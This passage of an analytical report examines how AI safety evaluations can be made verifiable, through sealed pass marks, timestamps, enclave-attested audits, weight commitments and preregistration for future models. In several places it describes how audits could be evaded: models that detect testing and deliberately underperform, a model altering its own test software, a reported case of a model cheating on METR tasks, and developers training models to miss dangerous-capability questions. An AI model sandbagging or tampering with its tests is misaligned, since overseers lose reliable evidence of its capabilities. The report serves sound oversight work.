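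If the limit is hidden, nobody can object to a weak pass mark before the result is known. For most safety tests, it therefore seems better to publish the limit and seal only the prompts. Neither approach helps if the developer runs the test itself, since it already has the questions. Once an evaluator makes the prompts public, later models may train on them, so it may be better to reveal them only to an auditor.

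A short sealed file is also easy to guess. If an outsider knows every field except the limit, they can hash versions of the file with limits of 1%, 2%, 3% and so on, and see which hash matches. The usual protection is a salt, a long random value that the author adds before hashing and keeps secret until the reveal. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) uses a salt in a scheme for AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. The judge publishes a salted hash of its score before it is told which model wrote the answer. It then reveals the score and the salt, and a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers normally keep jointly, recomputes the hash. The paper's demonstration runs on Anvil, which simulates a blockchain on a single computer, so it provides no independent dates.

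PRML has no required field for a salt, but the identifier that its software generates can serve as one if the evaluator keeps it secret. The identifier contains up to 74 random bits, or about 2 × 10^22 possibilities, too many to try without enormous computing power. A separate salt would be safer, because people don't usually treat identifiers as secrets.

Sealing can also support a claim about a model's capabilities. A developer may want to announce that its model has found a serious flaw in widely used software, but publishing the details before the maintainers repair it would help attackers. The developer can publish a salted hash of its report on the flaw and reveal the report after the repair. Readers can then confirm that the developer had this exact report when it published the hash. They still have to trust the developer about whether the model found the flaw and how much help it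 had. Selective revealing is a problem here too. If a developer publishes 100 hashes and reveals 60 reports, readers cannot tell whether the other 40 reports describe flaws awaiting repair or turned out to be mistaken.

### Three papers that dated their own rules

Falsify has used its format in public at least once. On 11 October 2026, it timestamped six pass marks for a test of SynthID-Text, an open-source watermark for AI-generated text. The results met the marks on eight of twelve outcomes, and Falsify published all twelve. Publishing the four failures is a good sign, although readers have only Falsify's word that the main run came after the timestamp.

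Three papers from the same year used other methods to date their rules. None tests a dangerous capability, but they show how strong the evidence of timing is in practice.

In *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) compared methods of deciding which stored results remain usable after an approval policy changes. They fixed 24 artificial scenarios and the expected answers on their own computers before the runs, but obtained an external timestamp only after all three repetitions, so it cannot show that the scenarios and answers came first. For a further eight scenarios, they obtained an RFC 3161 timestamp 90 seconds before the first run. The two sets of results are similar. A method that compares the contents of files handled every scenario correctly in both sets, while GNU Make, a standard program that by default compares the files' modification times,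 handled 18 of the first 24 and 5 of the later eight. The late timestamp probably did little harm, because deterministic code did the scoring and left no room for lucky runs, a protection that a test of a language model would not have.

Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, asked whether a model is more likely to disclose a missing search result if it has to attach a structured record to its answer. He uploaded the protocol, code and 100 pairs of test cases to a public GitHub repository before the first measured request. His evidence of timing is GitHub's own activity log. Before each later stage, his software also checked that the frozen files had not changed, and stopped if they had. In the first phase, GitHub received the frozen files at 12:25 UTC on 14 October and the model's 400 answers at 13:53. Any changes to the answers before upload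 therefore had to be made in less than an hour and a half, but an unreported trial could have been run just as quickly. Rocchia acknowledges that his checks cannot rule out a parallel copy of the project or a rewritten public history.

The frozen rules stopped Rocchia from claiming a result. He had required his own labels to match the AI judge's on at least 80% of answers in each category. In the category that decided the second phase, they matched on only 11 of 15 answers (73%), so he claimed neither an effect on the model's answers nor the absence of one. Without the rule, he could easily have accepted 73%.

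Bronder (2026), in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, used a text adventure to study how a test's design affects a model's false claims of success. Each run log records which version of the project's files produced it and whether the files had changes not yet committed to the version history. The main run of the second series began 18 seconds after Bronder committed its rules. The record is weaker elsewhere, as he discloses. He drafted the rules for the first series during the run, though before reading any results, and the log of one side experiment shows uncommitted changes.

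Forging this order of events seems easier than Bronder argues. He says it would mean fabricating logs of runs that took hours and millions of tokens, but somebody with genuine logs would only need to alter the recorded version number. The logs are good evidence against an honest mix-up, but an outside timestamp would be better evidence against fraud. Bronder says he has adopted such timestamps for his third series.

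Rocchia's evidence is the best of the three, because an outside source dated both the rules and the outputs. Liu and colleagues had an outside date for their second set of rules but only their own record of when the runs began. Even so, readers have only Rocchia's own account of the pilot he ran on ten pairs of cases before freezing his second phase.

### Who would use it

Öztürk's main evidence that evaluators need such a format comes from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government programme for testing companies' AI applications. In its *AIVF sandbox overview*, AI Verify Foundation asks participants to describe, among other things, the thresholds they used to tell good results from bad. Öztürk read all 29 case studies from the 2025 and 2026 rounds and found that a reader could recover the decision rule in three, and that only one stated an explicit numerical threshold.

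He has a financial interest in this result. His company sells evaluation records based on PRML, and the Manifund page that reports the count asks donors for up to $25,000. He discloses both, and he has published his classification of each document so that others can dispute it. The count is plausible, but it covers finished applications, not frontier models. The foundation also asks participants to publish only limited details and not their test results, so some may have had a rule but left it out. Even in the three cases where a reader can find the rule, nothing shows that it came before the result.

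Öztürk also reports what he considers the best objection to his project. An assurance firm told him that its managed assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing. If the firm and its client both hold a copy of the plan, neither can change it unnoticed by the other, so a hash adds little for them. It would add more for outsiders, who cannot see the plan and may suspect that the firm and the client agreed to revise it. The case for PRML is strongest when a developer tests its own model and the public has to rely on the claim, because no second party has a copy.

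The software is free, and Öztürk says each experiment requires only a single hash computation. Choosing a defensible pass mark is harder, and keeping receipts checkable for years also takes work. In August he was still seeking $5,000 for an independent security review and $3,000 for work on long-term verification.

Adoption has been slow. The UK AI Security Institute lists a PRML adapter among the extensions to Inspect, its testing software, and the OECD includes PRML in a public catalogue of AI tools. Falsify itself says these listings do not amount to adoption. In May 2026 Öztürk publicly predicted that the project would attract at least three outside contributors within 14 days. It attracted none, and he published an account of the failure.

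He has since said that he will stop developing the format and only maintain it unless one of three things happens by 1 February 2027: somebody who relies on evaluations makes a PRML receipt a condition for accepting them, a customer completes a paid engagement, or another testing framework builds in PRML as an option. A single paid engagement is easy to achieve, especially as he sets the price.

The deadline was originally 1 December 2026, and only adoption by another framework counted. Öztürk corrected the page on 29 August, explaining that he wanted to allow for pending funding decisions and to include evidence of demand. He said that both changes were already in his internal decision record but that he had not yet updated the page. He was right to disclose the old and new terms, but both changes make the test easier to pass, and outsiders have only his word for when he decided on them.

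## Proving that the tested model is the released model: attested and sealed audits

None of PRML's nine required fields identifies the model. An evaluator could freeze a pass mark, test one version of a model fairly and report a true score. If the developer then released a different version, the dated record would describe a system that users never receive. The developer might have trained the model further, or it might run the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) with different instructions and filters.

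### How the released system can differ

Brundage and colleagues use the term configuration drift for changes to the software around a model whose weights stay the same. A developer might edit the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), relax a filter, add a tool or change the routing, which determines which of several models answers a request. Even switching on web search after a weapons test would let the released system look up facts that the tested one lacked. Routing can also differ between users or times of day, so two customers of the same product may be using different systems.

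Developers also run many models at once, including older checkpoints, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An accurate audit of the flagship model can still miss a riskier model elsewhere in the company.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. At the first and cheapest, which they estimate would cost $300,000 to $600,000, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them and do not check the model's identity. At the second, which might cost $1 million or more, auditors would use statistical signatures to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company deployed. Only the fourth level includes signed evidence from the hardware, which they thought might be feasible in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

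### Results before and after safeguards

Because the safeguarded model refuses to answer, developers often test a version without safeguards that they will not release. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should publish results for both versions. Results without safeguards show what an attacker could do after bypassing them or stealing the weights, while results with safeguards show how well they work.

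The two results together support different decisions than either would alone. A dangerous model that reliably refuses harmful requests may be safe to offer through a controlled service, but the developer should not publish its weights. A dangerous model that complies needs stronger safeguards before any release. A model that has no dangerous capabilities but seldom refuses may be safe to release, but the developer should improve its safeguards before building a more capable successor. A model that has no dangerous capabilities and reliably refuses should be safe even if its safeguards fail.

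Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models from 2024. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which were mild enough that the models almost never refused. They had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with 10–15%.

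The conclusion depends heavily on the pass mark. If 60% accuracy is too high, OpenAI should strengthen GPT-4o's safeguards before deploying it. If up to 80% is acceptable, GPT-4o might be suitable for release. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the work, describes the researchers' marks of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance as arbitrary. The set of dangerous requests is also small, at 39. A model that complied with six of them would have a measured rate of 15%, below the 20% mark, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 30%.

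Few developers at the time reported results from both before and after safeguards were added. OpenAI did so for o1, whereas Anthropic reported only the results before safeguards and Google only those after. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", yet the models still refused requests.

One objection is that a developer needs only one sound argument for safety. If a model can't help build a weapon, it doesn't matter whether it refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that the second result still helps developers plan for later models and for the failure of safeguards. This is a good reason to run both tests, but it does not show that a claim based on only one is unsound. Such a claim needs to state which version it is based on.

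Testing two versions also makes it harder to prove that the tested model is the released one. Developers may train refusal and other skills at the same time, in which case a version without safeguards has to be built for the test. Its weights differ from the released model's, and readers have to trust that it is at least as capable. A hash can identify each version but can't establish that they are equally capable. The developer could provide some evidence by giving both versions questions that neither refuses and publishing the two scores.

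### Checking a model from its answers

Researchers have developed ways to infer from a service's answers whether it runs the model it advertises. This work mainly concerns companies that host or resell other developers' models and might substitute a cheaper one. In *API-TAIL* (2026), an auditor with a copy of the advertised model's weights calculates how likely that model was to produce each returned text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also covers models with public weights. *KBF* (2026) does not require the weights, but it compares the suspect service with an official one.

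These methods are poorly suited to a closed model that its own developer serves, because outsiders have neither the weights nor a separate official service to compare it with. An auditor who tested the model before release could keep its answers and compare them with answers from the released product. But the method in *KBF* identifies the whole service, not just the weights, so a harmless change of settings could look like a new model unless the auditor allows for it.

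It is also hard to detect a model that answers only some requests. If a service sends 1% of its requests to another model, a sample of 100 requests will include at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%,

and the auditor still has to recognise the odd answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that differences between models of the same family may be subtle and that a provider can obscure them by processing the answers. A provider that recognises an auditor's unusual questions can also send them to the right model. These tests may therefore catch a crude swap, but they seem unlikely to catch a few more days of training on the same model.

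### What an attested audit signs

Stronger evidence has to come from the computer that runs the test. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose hardware encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. As the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software loaded into it and signs these hashes, called measurements, with a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip. Anyone can check the signed statement, called an attestation, against the hardware maker's public key.

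The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test code and questions. The enclave creates a new encryption key and publishes it in an attestation. The developer and auditor check that the enclave's software measurements match software they trust. The developer then encrypts the model's weights, the auditor encrypts the test, and both send their files to the enclave, so neither can read the other's. The enclave runs the test, calculates a single overall score and hashes the model and the test. It signs these hashes together with its software measurements, publishes the attestation in a public log and shuts down.

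PRML's verifier accepts whatever score the evaluator types. An attested audit closes this gap because the enclave hashes the scoring code as well as the questions, so an evaluator cannot quietly regrade answers after the run. If the code contains the pass mark, the hash covers that too.

The published design appears to contain a mistake. Schnabl and colleagues write that the attestation also binds the result, but in their step-by-step listing the enclave signs only the two hashes and publishes the score separately. If a system were built exactly as listed, someone could present a false score with a genuine signature. Adding the score to the signed data would fix this.

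The method can also connect the audit to the released model. A customer sends a question to another enclave, which loads the model only if its hash matches the one in the audit. The enclave returns the answer with a signature covering the model's hash, the question, the answer and the audit score. This is much better evidence than a statistical comparison of answers, but it requires the developer to serve customers from enclaves, which could be expensive.

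The prototype ran a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three public tests, covering general knowledge (MMLU), summaries of news articles and responses to toxic messages. The enclave used ordinary processors instead of the graphics processors (GPUs) that normally run such models. The researchers also had to quantise the model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory, and they used this version in every set-up except the GPU one.

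| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, full precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

An attested run on the prototype costs about 48 times as much as a GPU run. Schnabl and colleagues report a figure of 21.7 times, but that compares the GPU run ($0.12) with a run on an ordinary processor outside the enclave ($2.61), and the enclave more than doubles the latter cost. They expect enclaves that include GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

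The same quantised model scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on MMLU in the three set-ups without a GPU. The researchers attribute the difference to random choices in generating answers. With a pass mark of 50%, the model would have passed twice and failed once. An attestation proves that a score came from a real run, but a developer and auditor who repeated the test could still publicise only the best score. Readers would have to check the log for other attempts.

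Quantisation is another weakness. The developer can quantise the model inside an enclave and obtain an attestation that the smaller model came from the larger one, but this doesn't prove that the two perform equally well. On MMLU, the quantised model scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the full one, partly because the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. In a test for dangerous capabilities, such a loss would make the full model look safer than it is.

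Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the secure hardware, and researchers have published several attacks on such products. The parties could repeat the audit on hardware from several makers and let readers decide whose signature to believe. This would make the result harder to forge, but the weights and questions would leak if any one product failed.

### Committing to the model before seeing the test

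A developer can also bind itself to a model without an enclave by publishing a commitment to the weights. A sound commitment is hiding, meaning the published value reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, meaning the developer cannot later present different weights that match it. A short PRML file needs a salt to be hiding because outsiders can guess its contents, but nobody could guess the billions of weights in an unpublished model.

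The developer can then use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true that doesn't reveal the information behind it. For example, the developer could prove, without revealing the weights, that the committed model answered at least 95% of the auditor's questions correctly. After release, the developer could attach a similar proof to each answer to show that the same model produced it.

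*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a certificate can be valid and still mislead. If the developer sees the audit questions before it commits, it can prepare a model that does well on them but behaves differently on others. The commitment then binds the developer to that model, and every proof is correct. In the paper's experiments, a model could pass an audit with over 99% accuracy but score below 30% on new data from the same source. Fairness audits gave similar results, and standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data regularly failed to reveal the problem.

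Of nine published certification schemes examined, six were at least partly vulnerable. Several of the papers describing the schemes either did not state when the developer sees the audit data or suggested using public datasets, which a developer can study in advance.

Most of the experiments used decision trees, simple models that sort records by a series of yes-or-no questions, with only preliminary tests on neural networks. A large language model might not show such an extreme gap. But developers already know that training on leaked test questions raises scores, and a test for dangerous capabilities gives them a reason to lower them instead. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them incorrectly while the model kept the underlying knowledge.

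The remedy is to fix the order of events. The developer commits to the model, then the auditor draws new questions, and only then does the developer prove the score. Luck and colleagues calculate how much confidence this gives. Suppose that the highest acceptable error rate is *t*, and that the auditor asks *n* random questions and passes the model if its measured error rate is at most *t* + *δ*, where *δ* is a margin for chance. The probability of passing a model whose true error rate exceeds *t* + 2*δ* is then at most

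2e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 questions and a margin of two percentage points, this is about 0.0007. If the limit is 5%, the auditor can accept a measured rate of up to 7% and be confident that the true rate is at most 9%. With 400 questions, as in the PRML example, the same confidence requires a margin of ten points, so the auditor could rule out only rates above 25%. The formula is cautious, especially for rare errors, but it suggests that a small test can't support a precise guarantee, however carefully the parties seal it.

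The auditor needs new questions for each model because the developer sees them during the proof. An enclave keeps the questions secret, so the auditor can reuse them and the order matters less. This works only if the developer has never seen the questions, which rules out the developer's own tests and public ones like the three in the *Attestable Audits* prototype.

Committing first does not prevent every form of cheating. Luck and colleagues also weakened a certificate about the privacy of training data without seeing any audit data, because the certificate relied on data the developer had chosen.

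### A double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report what they believe was the first test to keep both a company's advanced closed model and another organisation's private questions secret. The test used Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had used GPT-2, a small public model, and five rows of sample data.

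Google supplied the weights and the code that runs the model. MLCommons, an organisation that maintains AI benchmarks, supplied prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, its test of hazardous behaviour. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and no model had processed them before. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditing organisation, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and evaluated them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test on the same model with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

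The AILuminate test ran in an enclave on Google's cloud, using an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU with built-in encryption. PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, coordinated the run. Before sending any files, each party can ask the enclave for an attestation, which contains signed hashes of the enclave's software, and compare the hashes with the expected values. The party sends a random number with the request, and the reply must include it, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. The enclave runs code only after both parties approve it.

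PySyft lets companies that want to keep some of that code secret redact parts of it, provided that the hidden parts call only approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave. Google did not manage to meet this condition for Gemini because it would have had to replace too much of its own code. AVERI therefore could not inspect or restrict everything that handled its prompts, and it accepted the arrangement after Google told it about this limit.

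Trask and colleagues disclose two other weaknesses. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and check that the hash matched, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation. They argue that an enclave is safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude. In this test, however, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, and AVERI needed to protect its prompts from Google. There is no sign that Google abused its position, but the arrangement is weaker than one on a neutral company's cloud.

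The paper is better evidence that the method is practical than that the model is safe. It gives no scores, and it identifies the benchmark as AILuminate 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another. A frozen protocol would have prevented that ambiguity. AVERI's staff evaluated the answers after decrypting them, so the attestation apparently would not have covered the grading. The paper also reports no hash of the weights and no comparison between the tested model and the one Google serves to customers. Half of the thirty authors list Google as an affiliation.

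They put the enclave's computing overhead at less than 5%, far below the figure for *Attestable Audits*, but they took this number from an NVIDIA article and did not measure it in their own run. In their experience, most of the burden came from legal agreements and code review. Hardware still limits audits of larger models, because this test used a single GPU and models with trillions of parameters would need enclaves that span many GPUs.

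### Weak tests and changed deployments

An attestation, like a timestamp, does not show whether the test was good. The signature is still genuine if the model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors look for this behaviour from the second level of the Brundage framework upwards, using access to the model's internal workings. A sealed enclave might not allow that access.

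The hardware hashes software as it loads, so the hash does not cover changes made during the run. Trask and colleagues explain that an administrator with access could change the code after the enclave had issued its signed hash. Elsewhere, they suggest that an enclave would stop at once if a model altered its own test software, because the hash would no longer match. To guard against such a change, the enclave would need to repeat its measurements during the run or prevent changes to the software.

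Matching weights also do not show that the deployed system behaves like the tested one. After release, the developer could give the audited model a new system prompt, remove a filter or let it use the internet, and the model would still pass every check of its weights. An enclave could reveal such changes by hashing these components together with the weights. But developers revise prompts and filters often, and if each revision voided the audit, the certificate might rarely be valid. If small revisions were exempt, somebody would have to decide which ones were small. Brundage and colleagues propose that the validity conditions of each finding specify the model version, safety settings and form of deployment, along with criteria for the changes that require a new test. They acknowledge that the field has not yet agreed on those criteria.

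## Preregistering a test for a model that does not yet exist

None of the methods described so far stops an evaluator from trying a test in private and then depositing a plan for the version that gave the result they wanted. Timestamps, hashes and enclaves record only what happens after the evaluator decides to use them.

Vaccaro quotes John Horton and colleagues, who doubt the benefit of preregistering an experiment on an AI model when it costs "$1 and 30 seconds". She replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher tries. Besides the account of pilot work mentioned earlier, her template asks researchers to attest that they have not begun collecting data, though she accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie on the form.

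Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a remedy that depends less on the researcher's honesty. The researcher registers the experiment, then runs it on a model released afterwards, which they could not have tried before registering.

### What the plan has to specify

Under either approach, the plan has to be specific enough to rule out convenient choices later. Vaccaro asks for the exact model version, its settings, its limits on tokens and retries, and the full text of every prompt. For a model accessed over the internet, she also asks for the date of access, because a company may change the model without renaming it. If another AI model grades the answers, the researcher also has to fix that model's version and prompt, and set a rule for when it refuses to grade.

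Researchers who want to show that a result holds across several models or prompts have to list them all in advance and report every result. Testing three models and reporting all three gives much better evidence than testing six and reporting only the three that worked. Vaccaro also suggests registering a range of set-ups with a rule for combining the results, such as taking the worst case. This would suit a test for dangerous capabilities, where the highest score from any registered set-up could be compared with the pass mark.

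Her template allows changes after a pilot if the researcher wrote the rule for them beforehand. For example, a researcher might commit in the plan to switching to harder questions from a reserve set if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. This is stricter than PREP-Eval, which lets evaluators decide on a change after seeing the pilot as long as they document it.

### The next-model protocol

Thomas and colleagues write about research that uses language models as measuring instruments. Suppose a researcher claims that a programme helps people eat less and asks a model to judge this from participants' food diaries. The first prompt shows no effect, so the researcher rewords it, adjusts the settings and tries again until the result is statistically significant. This is called p-hacking. Anyone who repeats the published procedure on the same model may get the same false result.

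Under the protocol, the researcher can experiment freely on current models. They then register the final procedure and a rule defining which future models are eligible, and run the procedure on the first eligible model released. The protocol relies on the fact that a prompt tuned to mislead one model often fails on another.

The eligibility rule needs to be precise enough for a stranger to apply to any new release. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting measurable conditions, such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score. The plan should also state what happens if a company launches a new family, and what share of a model's answers must be unusable to justify skipping it. Without that last rule, a researcher could find a reason to reject any model that gave an unwelcome result.

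### An experiment with no true effects

To test the protocol, Thomas and colleagues chose two tasks in which any positive finding had to be false. In one, models judged whether humans or AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020. The reviews predate public language models, so presumably none were written by AI. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of daily food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, and the second day was lower in 49 of the 100 pairs.

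The researchers prepared 11 configurations. Some used leading language or worked examples, while others changed the randomness of the answers or presented ten items at once. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. The researchers tested the configurations on 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, registered their plan on 25 March 2026, and then tested six later models. One of the 20 models gave no usable answers on the reviews, and two gave none on the diaries.

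Their main measure, the mitigation rate, is the share of hacks that stop working on the next model:

mitigation rate = (hacks that fail on the next model) / (hacks for which there is a next model).

| | Hacks | Failed on the next model | Mitigation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews, all models | 23 | 17 | 73.9% | 54–88% |
| Food diaries, all models | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 58–84% |
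| First model after registration, both tasks | 7 | 6 | 85.7% | 49–97% |

The last row is the confirmatory result, and the first two rows also include its seven hacks. Thomas and colleagues give no interval for it, but the method they used for the others gives the wide range shown.

The diary results are weaker than they look. About 27% of the hacks carried over to the next model, but 24% of all usable combinations of model and configuration counted as hacks, so a configuration's success on one model barely predicted its success on the next. Chance could explain this, since a model guessing at random would choose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs, the threshold for a hack, about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues deliberately set this threshold low to detect small shifts. Only two of the 184 usable combinations reached 59%, the level they give for statistical significance. In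 this task, the protocol seems mostly to have blocked lucky results, and testing the same model on 100 new diary pairs might have worked about as well.

The peer reviews are better evidence that some hacks really do persist. About 26% carried over, compared with a base rate of 12%.

### Stress tests and real effects

A determined researcher would choose a configuration strategically rather than at random, so Thomas and colleagues tested two strategies: registering the configuration with the strongest false effect on the latest model, and registering the one that had hacked the most models so far. The mitigation rate stayed at or above 60% under both. It was at least 50% within each company's models, although some of these groups were very small. It also stayed high under most other definitions of a hack, but not when the threshold was very low.

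The protocol would be useless if it also hid real effects. To check whether it did, the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day was truly lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. They then compared how often an effect found on one model reappeared on the next model with how often it reappeared when they measured the same model again. The confidence intervals overlapped at every strength of effect. This suggests that changing models reduces power only slightly, but it does not rule out a modest loss, and the researchers ran this check only on the diaries.

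Registration prevents a researcher from searching for a new configuration when a newer model comes out. Waiting for the newer model without registering anything does not give the same protection, because four of the six later models could still be hacked by at least one configuration.

Someone could also register many plans in private and reveal only the one that worked, as with PRML files. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted, where they registered their own plan, blocks near-duplicates. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, it also links similar plans submitted within days of each other, so a reader of one can find the rest. These safeguards help, but they can't detect plans spread across several registries.

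### Which release counts?

The confirmatory model was xAI's Grok 4.20. Thomas and colleagues write that it did not exist when they registered their plan on 25 March. Their rule relied on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and its *Grok 4.20* page dates the release to 31 March. However, SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026), the developer's own record, show that Grok 4.20 was live on 10 March, 15 days before the registration. OpenRouter lists test scores for versions labelled "0309" and "0309 v2", so the model may have changed in between, and it is unclear which version the researchers used.

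Nothing suggests that they tried Grok 4.20 early, and the conclusion barely depends on its release date. If Grok 4.20 was released on 10 March, Claude Opus 4.7 is the first eligible model and Grok 4.20 is the model before it. In the published results, four of Grok's five hacks do not carry over to Claude Opus 4.7.

The choice of starting model matters about as much. The seven hacks in the confirmatory result are those that worked on GPT-5.4, which was not among the pilot models named in the registration. Thomas and colleagues say that adding GPT-5.4 does not affect the confirmatory analysis, but it changes the count. If the analysis starts from GPT-5.3, the newest model they had named, five of five hacks fail. The three versions of the result (six of seven, four of five and five of five) support the same conclusion. In a safety test with a strict pass mark, a similar ambiguity could decide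 whether the model passes.

### Developers see their models first

The study tests two yes-or-no labelling tasks, not safety claims. A safety evaluation measures the model itself, so an evaluator can't replace it with whichever model comes out next. The developer also has access to its model long before release.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) show how developers can use such access on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. The site let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in one month before the release of Llama 4. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Eight of the 13 authors disclose that they work for Cohere,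 a competing developer.

Outsiders rarely learn how many versions of a model a company tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore ask how many hidden tries it would take to undermine a published lead. The same arithmetic applies to an evaluator who tries several scoring rules.

One leaderboard claim they examined had a lead of 3.01 standard errors. A model no better than its rival would show a lead that large by luck about 0.13% of the time in a single try, and about 3.5% of the time at least once in 27 independent tries. For another claim, with a lead of 2.61 standard errors, the probability over 27 tries is about 11.5%, which is above the usual 5% threshold. But versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and in Yang and Chen's examples 27 versions are equivalent to between five and 19 independent ones. The second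 claim would meet the threshold with five independent versions (2%) but not with 19 (8%), and only the company has the data to determine which number is closer.

The same reasoning applies to a safety test, except that the developer benefits from the lowest score. An outsider could demand a larger margin below the danger threshold to allow for hidden tries. However, Yang and Chen's guarantee does not cover versions that a company designs in response to earlier scores, which is how developers normally improve a model. Limiting or recording the tries would be better.

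### How to bind a developer

Preregistering a test for the next model would bind a developer only if the developer registered its plan before it could test that model, which means before the training run that produces it. If it waited until shortly before release, it would have months to run private trials first. Several parties would need to freeze different parts of the record.

| Who | What they freeze | Deadline |
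|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which future models the plan covers, the pass mark, the minimum elicitation and the claim to be made for each outcome | Before the new training run starts |
| Outside evaluator | The scoring code, the exclusions and the method for producing questions | Before receiving access to the model |
| Developer | The model's weights, system prompt and filters | Before the final test |
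| Auditor or regulator | The date of each deposit, the start of training and a log of earlier trials | As each event happens |

The start of training is hard to define because a developer often builds a new model by training an old one further. The plan could treat any further training as a new run, but that might require a new deposit every few days. A more practical rule would probably cover only models that the developer intends to release or use widely inside the company. An auditor would need access to the training logs to check the dates.

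A developer also has more control than an academic researcher over which model comes next. If the plan covered only the first model released, the developer could quietly drop a version that failed and train another. The plan should cover the first version submitted for the final test, and the developer should publish that result even if it never releases the model. The developer could still repair the model and test it again, as long as it reported both results.

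Freezing the elicitation needs more care, because prompts tuned on one model often fail on the next. This helps Thomas and colleagues by blocking false results, but in a test for dangerous capabilities it could make a new model look safer than it is. Evaluators should therefore treat the frozen prompts and tools as a minimum and be free to add others that might raise the score.

The protocol would be easier to apply to outside evaluators. They could register a test for the next major model from any of several named developers, and the developer's access logs would record when they first used the model. They should seal the questions, though, so that the developer cannot train on them.

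Developers already do something similar when they reuse a test. A pass mark in one system card can serve as a dated plan for the next model, but only if the developer commits to using the same test and pass mark again. Otherwise, the developer can drop the test or change the mark after seeing the new score.

The wait is a minor inconvenience for researchers. Thomas and colleagues calculate that someone who registered on a random day during their study would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next model. A developer would not have to wait, but its plan might be months old by the time training ended. By then the test could be too easy or its tools out of date, and the developer would have to amend the plan after it already had the new model.

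## When scoring rules are open or wrong: METR, ARC Prize and FrontierMath in 2026

Even an old, public and widely accepted evaluation plan can leave its scoring rule open or specify the wrong one. Both problems affected well-known measurements of AI capabilities in 2026.

### METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses the 50% time horizon as its main measure of how long a task a model can handle. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

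METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β),

where *t* is the time a human needs, *H* is the time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the model succeeds half the time.

Results on the longest tasks can change *H* greatly. If *β* is 0.6 and the curve shows a model completing 60% of eight-hour tasks, its horizon is about 16 hours. At 85%, the horizon is about 144 hours. A scoring rule that affects a quarter of the attempts at long tasks could multiply the horizon by nine.

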